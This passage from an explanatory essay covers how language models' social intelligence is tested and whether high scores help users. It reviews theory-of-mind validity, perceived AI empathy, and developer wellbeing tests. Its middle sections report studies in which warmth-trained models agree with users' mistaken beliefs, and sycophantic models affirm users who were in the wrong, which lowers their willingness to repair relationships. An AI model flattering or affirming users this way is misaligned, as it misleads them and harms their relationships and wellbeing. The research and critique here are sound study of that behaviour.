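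Other results were much less like human reasoning. The largest model couldn't reliably say who had put the wine in the garage. It is hard to imagine a person working out David's false belief from the story without knowing that he had put the wine there. When the last sentence began "Marta thinks", the model favoured the garage, although Marta had moved the wine herself. The word "thinks" apparently pushed it towards the old location, regardless of whose belief the sentence described.

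These models had at most 13 billion parameters, and the best current models would probably answer all of these questions correctly. The study is useful mainly for its method. Asking about the facts a belief depends on can show whether a correct answer about the belief is part of a coherent picture of the scene, even without access to the model's internals.

### Problems that most benchmarks share

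Poor evidence of validity is common across language-model benchmarks, not only social ones. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these, 78% defined what they were meant to measure, but nearly half of the definitions were contested. Only 53% came with any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are approximate, because reviewers who read the same papers agreed only moderately.

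By these standards, *NICE* is careful work. It has explicit definitions, a human comparison, statistical tests and several rounds of expert review. But the experts judged whether the questions looked suitable, which isn't evidence that the scores predict anything else.

One of the eight recommendations from Bean and colleagues is to test separately for other skills that a task requires. With the transparent bag of popcorn, for example, a researcher would also ask the model whether Sam can see what is inside. If a benchmark requires single-letter answers, researchers should check whether that format lowers the score.

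### Should researchers stop giving human tests to models?

Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using human tests to evaluate AI and develop tests specifically for it. They compare the current practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero wouldn't mean the robot was dead. Psychologists choose and calibrate questions for a particular human population, so the questions may not work for a language model, and the model may not have the trait at all.

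The objection that human tests don't measure the same thing in models is strongest for constructs such as anxiety, which depend on having feelings. It is weaker for perspective-taking, because a colleague can notice whether a model allows for what they haven't read. Sühr and colleagues accept that comparing people and models on human tests can be informative, but they object to treating the scores as measurements of a human trait without checking that the test still works.

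That check is hard to do because tests of invariance need many separate test-takers from a defined population, and it isn't obvious what the population of language models is. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many are modified versions of a few originals, so they aren't fully separate test-takers. Researchers also disagree about whether a model counts as an individual or as a whole population, because one model can play many characters.

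A new test doesn't avoid these problems, because it needs a population too. It also needs its own evidence of validity, whereas human tests already have some for people, though often not much.

*A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement of Human Psychology* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) holds that researchers can use psychologists' methods to examine what models do without settling whether they truly understand. It also warns that models' theory-of-mind abilities are fragile and depend on the context. Using human tests this way is defensible if researchers make narrower claims. They can report that GPT-5 can nearly always say whether Mary knows about the mouldy crisps without assuming that GPT-5 resembles a person, but they need such assumptions to conclude that it understands other people as well as an adult does.

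The narrower claim is less convenient because a tester must also check whether GPT-5 can predict what characters like Mary will do, and its predictions were often wrong. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with tests of sexism, racism and morality. Seventeen models gave moderately consistent answers when the wording changed, but according to Sühr and colleagues' summary, the models' scores were not a valid guide to how they behaved in realistic tasks.

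Researchers can partly make up for this with experiments that would be impossible in people. They can give a model the same story a thousand times, changing one word each time, and it won't remember the previous version. They can also compare copies of the model from different stages of training, or alter the activity of a single attention head.

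## Does a high score mean that people are better served?

A high score on a test of social intelligence is not yet good evidence that a model serves its users well. People can like and trust a reply that makes them less willing to make up after a quarrel, so a model can please its users without helping them. Whether test scores are linked to outcomes outside the test is a question of criterion validity, and researchers have to decide which outcome matters before they can answer it.

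### Choosing the outcome

Suppose Nadia has quarrelled with her sister and asks a chatbot what to do. Afterwards she might feel understood. She might like the reply and prefer it to another, and she might reach her immediate goal of writing her sister a message. A month later, the two of them might be on better terms.

A reply that takes Nadia's side could easily achieve the first two outcomes and make the last one less likely. Researchers can measure every outcome except the last as soon as the conversation ends. To find out how she is doing later, they have to contact her again, and by then many things besides the chatbot will have affected her. The right choice also depends on why she wrote. If she wrote only to vent, feeling understood may be all she wanted.

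Many tests of conversation rely on whether people like a reply. *AttuneBench*'s participants chose between replies, for example, and SocialArena's annotators voted on them. But liking may not be an outcome. A vote for a reply may be just another way to score it, like the judges' ratings in Ford and Tisak's interviews.

### Feeling heard

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, separated the effect of who wrote a message from the effect of who the recipient thought had written it. Messages written by AI made recipients feel more heard than messages written by people, but recipients felt less heard when they believed a message came from an AI.

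The two effects roughly cancelled out. Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) point out in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* that people in this experiment felt equally heard by AI and by humans when the labels were accurate. This comparison is the closest to ordinary use, since people who open a chatbot usually know they are talking to an AI.

In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) report nine studies in which 6,282 participants read AI-written replies presented as the work of either a person or an AI. The text was the same, so any difference in ratings had to come from what participants believed about its author. Participants rated the replies as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a person had written them. Some were willing to wait days or weeks for a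 human reply rather than get a chatbot's immediately, according to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*. Participants also valued a supposedly human reply less if they suspected that the writer had used AI to edit it.

*Influence of believed AI involvement* gives an idea of the size of this effect. The experiment compared ratings from 1,050 people who read medical advice labelled as coming from a human, an AI, or both.

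In this 2024 experiment, labelling advice as human rather than AI raised its empathy ratings by 0.27 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.42). If ratings follow a bell curve, a random reader of the "human" advice would give a higher empathy rating than a random reader of the "AI" advice about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The label had a similar effect on how reliable the advice seemed, but none on how easy it was to understand.

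Later work has found the same pattern. PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* describes a study of 84 graduate students in clinical psychology. *AI-Generated Empathy* (2026), a review, treats the appeal of AI's wording and the lower ratings that come with an AI label as two opposing effects. Most experiments assigned people to receive empathy from a human or an AI. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026) let them choose, and they chose human empathy even though they rated AI empathy higher.

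HEART's raters didn't know who had written each reply, so its scores probably overstate how supported people would feel by a chatbot if they knew it was one. This matters less when researchers compare models, since people would know that all of them were chatbots. Knowing may also matter less in a longer conversation. Ovsyannikova and colleagues cite a study in which people talked about their feelings for 25 minutes and benefited emotionally whether they believed their partner was a person or an AI.

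### Training a model to be warm

Feeling heard is weak evidence that the advice was good. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the content the same. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies, and human raters confirmed that the trained versions sounded warmer.

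The warm versions made more mistakes on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models had error rates of 4% to 35%, depending on the task, and warmth training raised these by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 points, which can only describe some models and conditions.

The researchers also added a personal remark, a wrong belief or both to the same questions. For example, a user might ask for the capital of France and say they think it is London.

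| What the user added | Extra errors by the warm versions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 points |
| Deference to the model | 5.2 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
| A wrong belief | 11 points |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

The warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to agree with users' mistaken beliefs. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter people too much. Their accuracy fell most when the user was sad, which is when people may most want warmth and when a wrong answer about medicine could do particular harm.

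Retraining a model on any new replies might make it less accurate, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, direct versions of the same replies. The error rates of these models ranged from 3 percentage points higher than those of the originals to 13 points lower. The warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect of warm training to 7 points.

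Standard tests of knowledge and mathematics would mostly not have revealed the problem. The warm models did about as well on them as the originals, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A developer who checked only those scores and a rating of warmth would have seen an improvement.

The experiment shows that a test which rewards a comforting tone can give a higher score to the less trustworthy version of a model. It doesn't show that socially intelligent models are less accurate, because warmth is only a style. Somebody who acts wisely, in Thorndike's sense, also knows when a friend needs to hear that they are wrong.

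### Taking the user's side

Accuracy is harder to check when someone asks whether they were right to shout at their sister than when they ask for the capital of France. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied "social sycophancy", in which a model affirms users' actions, views or self-image. A model can do this while disagreeing with what the user literally wrote, for instance by telling someone who says they did something wrong that they did what was right for them.

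The researchers tested 11 models, which on average affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One set of questions came from 2,000 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but the models still affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of cases.

Three experiments with 2,405 participants then tested how such replies affect people. In two, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of four disputes and read a reply that either supported or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a sycophantic or a critical model. The sycophantic model affirmed users about as often as leading commercial systems do.

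The table shows how much the sycophantic replies changed each rating, in points on a seven-point scale, compared with the critical ones.

| Rating | Imagined dispute, varied style | Imagined dispute, varied label | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
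| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Sycophantic replies reduced people's willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship by about 28%, 21% and 10% in the three experiments. Yet people rated these replies as better and trusted their source more. Choosing an adviser by those ratings would have meant choosing the one that made reconciliation less likely.

A warm, human-like style made no significant difference to people's willingness to repair. Labeling the advice as written by a person rather than an AI raised trust and perceived quality, much as in the studies of empathy, but it made no significant difference to willingness to repair either.

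These experiments had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as support. The results therefore can't show how much sycophancy reduced willingness to repair and how much criticism increased it. The results also concern intentions rather than later behaviour. In an exploratory analysis, participants wrote letters to the other person, and 75% of those written after critical replies contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% after sycophantic ones. Writing a letter is closer to behaviour than stating an intention, but nobody sent the letters, so the experiments didn't test whether they helped repair the relationship.

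Cheng and colleagues also found that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective. Better perspective-taking may therefore not make a model a better adviser. A model might work out what Nadia wants to hear and leave out her sister's point of view. A test like SAGE, which scores a model by the simulated user's final mood, could give that reply a high score.

### Can models be both warm and accurate?

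Ibrahim and colleagues' results come from one fairly simple kind of training, and developers can reasonably reply that they could train for warmth and accuracy together. The researchers suggest that developers could reward both qualities at once, or train models on examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists. They consider it an open question whether either method would preserve both qualities.

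There is some evidence in favour. Cheng and colleagues' first experiment included critical replies in a warm style, which shows that a message can be friendly without taking the user's side. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Claude Cuts Sycophancy 50% in New Relationship Guidance Models*, Anthropic also reduced sycophancy by training Claude Opus 4.7 on artificial conversations about relationship advice, based on situations in which Claude tended to be sycophantic. The model was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance, and it also improved in other areas.

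A model could become less sycophantic by becoming colder, so a fall in sycophancy alone doesn't show that training has reduced the trade-off between warmth and accuracy. To test that, researchers would need to measure both in the same answers, including answers to sad or mistaken users. Careful training can probably reduce the trade-off, since the warm style in Ibrahim and colleagues' study came from rewriting replies, with no reward for staying correct.

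### When the skill belongs to the user

It is easier to measure whether people reach a goal than whether their lives improve, and one large study connects reaching a goal with the user's perspective-taking rather than the AI's. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B.

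People answered 55.5% of the questions correctly on their own, while GPT-4o alone scored 71% and Llama 39%. After adjusting for the difficulty of the questions and people's abilities, working with GPT-4o improved people's performance by an estimated 24 percentage points and working with Llama by 16. Llama therefore helped even though it scored lower than the average person. People also improved on questions that the AI couldn't solve alone, so they were not simply copying its answers.

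Conversation seems to have mattered here. Riedl and Weidmann applied their method to an older dataset in which 1,621 people either worked alone or received fixed AI advice that they couldn't discuss. On every question the AI got wrong, people with the advice did worse than people without it.

The researchers estimated each person's ability to solve problems alone and, separately, with AI. In the group whose solo ability they could measure best, the two abilities correlated at .64, so the best solo performers weren't always the best with AI. The researchers then scored users' messages for signs of theory of mind, such as inferring what the AI knew. People with higher scores did better with AI but no better alone. The AI's replies also improved when a user's perspective-taking rose from one moment to the next.

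This is a good example of criterion validity, because a measure of social skill predicted success at something else. But the researchers scored the messages that people wrote, so the result isn't evidence about the models' social intelligence. A user who realises that a model lacks some information can supply it, and the model may then do well without detecting that it was missing. The study also tested only two models, so it couldn't show whether models with better social skills help people more. GPT-4o's larger benefit could come from being better at physics, and the difference between the two models was uncertain.

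The score may also partly reflect clear writing. It didn't predict how well people did alone, but that doesn't rule this out, because people working alone only had to choose an answer. Riedl and Weidmann suggest that people adapt to the AI while current models don't yet adapt to people, but the two models they tested date from 2024.

### What developers measure

Developers publish some relevant tests in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's capabilities and risks. In October 2025, OpenAI introduced a test of emotional reliance in an addendum to GPT-5's card. A second language model grades whether the tested model's replies break the company's rules about unhealthy dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT.

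OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports six tests for users under 18, including one on emotional reliance. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all six, and improved most on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. OpenAI draws these tests from difficult cases, so the scores don't show how often such problems occur in ordinary use. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, also covers mental health tests with simulated users.

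Anthropic measures sycophancy directly. In December 2025, it described its work on users' wellbeing as covering both sycophancy and conversations about suicide and self-harm. Its 2026 cards also give results for user wellbeing. The June card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that some responses to discussions of suicide and self-harm had got worse. Anthropic says it largely fixed this by changing the standing instructions Claude receives in Anthropic's app. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on user wellbeing.

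Tests of this kind can catch dangerous replies before many people see them. But they examine only replies, so they can't detect emotional reliance, which develops in the user, often over months. A lonely teenager could come to depend on a chatbot that never breaks a rule. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a July 2026 review, describes emotional reliance in some heavy users as a risk that researchers have observed. It treats other risks, inferred from companies' incentives to keep people engaged, as hypotheses to test rather than established harms to the population.

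### Linking scores to outcomes

None of these studies tested whether models with higher benchmark scores leave their users better off. Yin's and Rubin's teams measured how people felt about messages, Cheng and colleagues measured intentions after a conversation, and Riedl and Weidmann linked a user's skill to how well the user and the AI performed together. To test this, researchers could randomly assign people to models with different scores and follow up later, ideally with people like Nadia's sister as well as users like Nadia.

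Such a study would need many models as well as many users. With ten models, even a correlation of .6 between their benchmark scores and their users' average outcomes would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The study would also have to control for general ability, because a model that knows more medicine and law may give Nadia better help whether or not it understands her.
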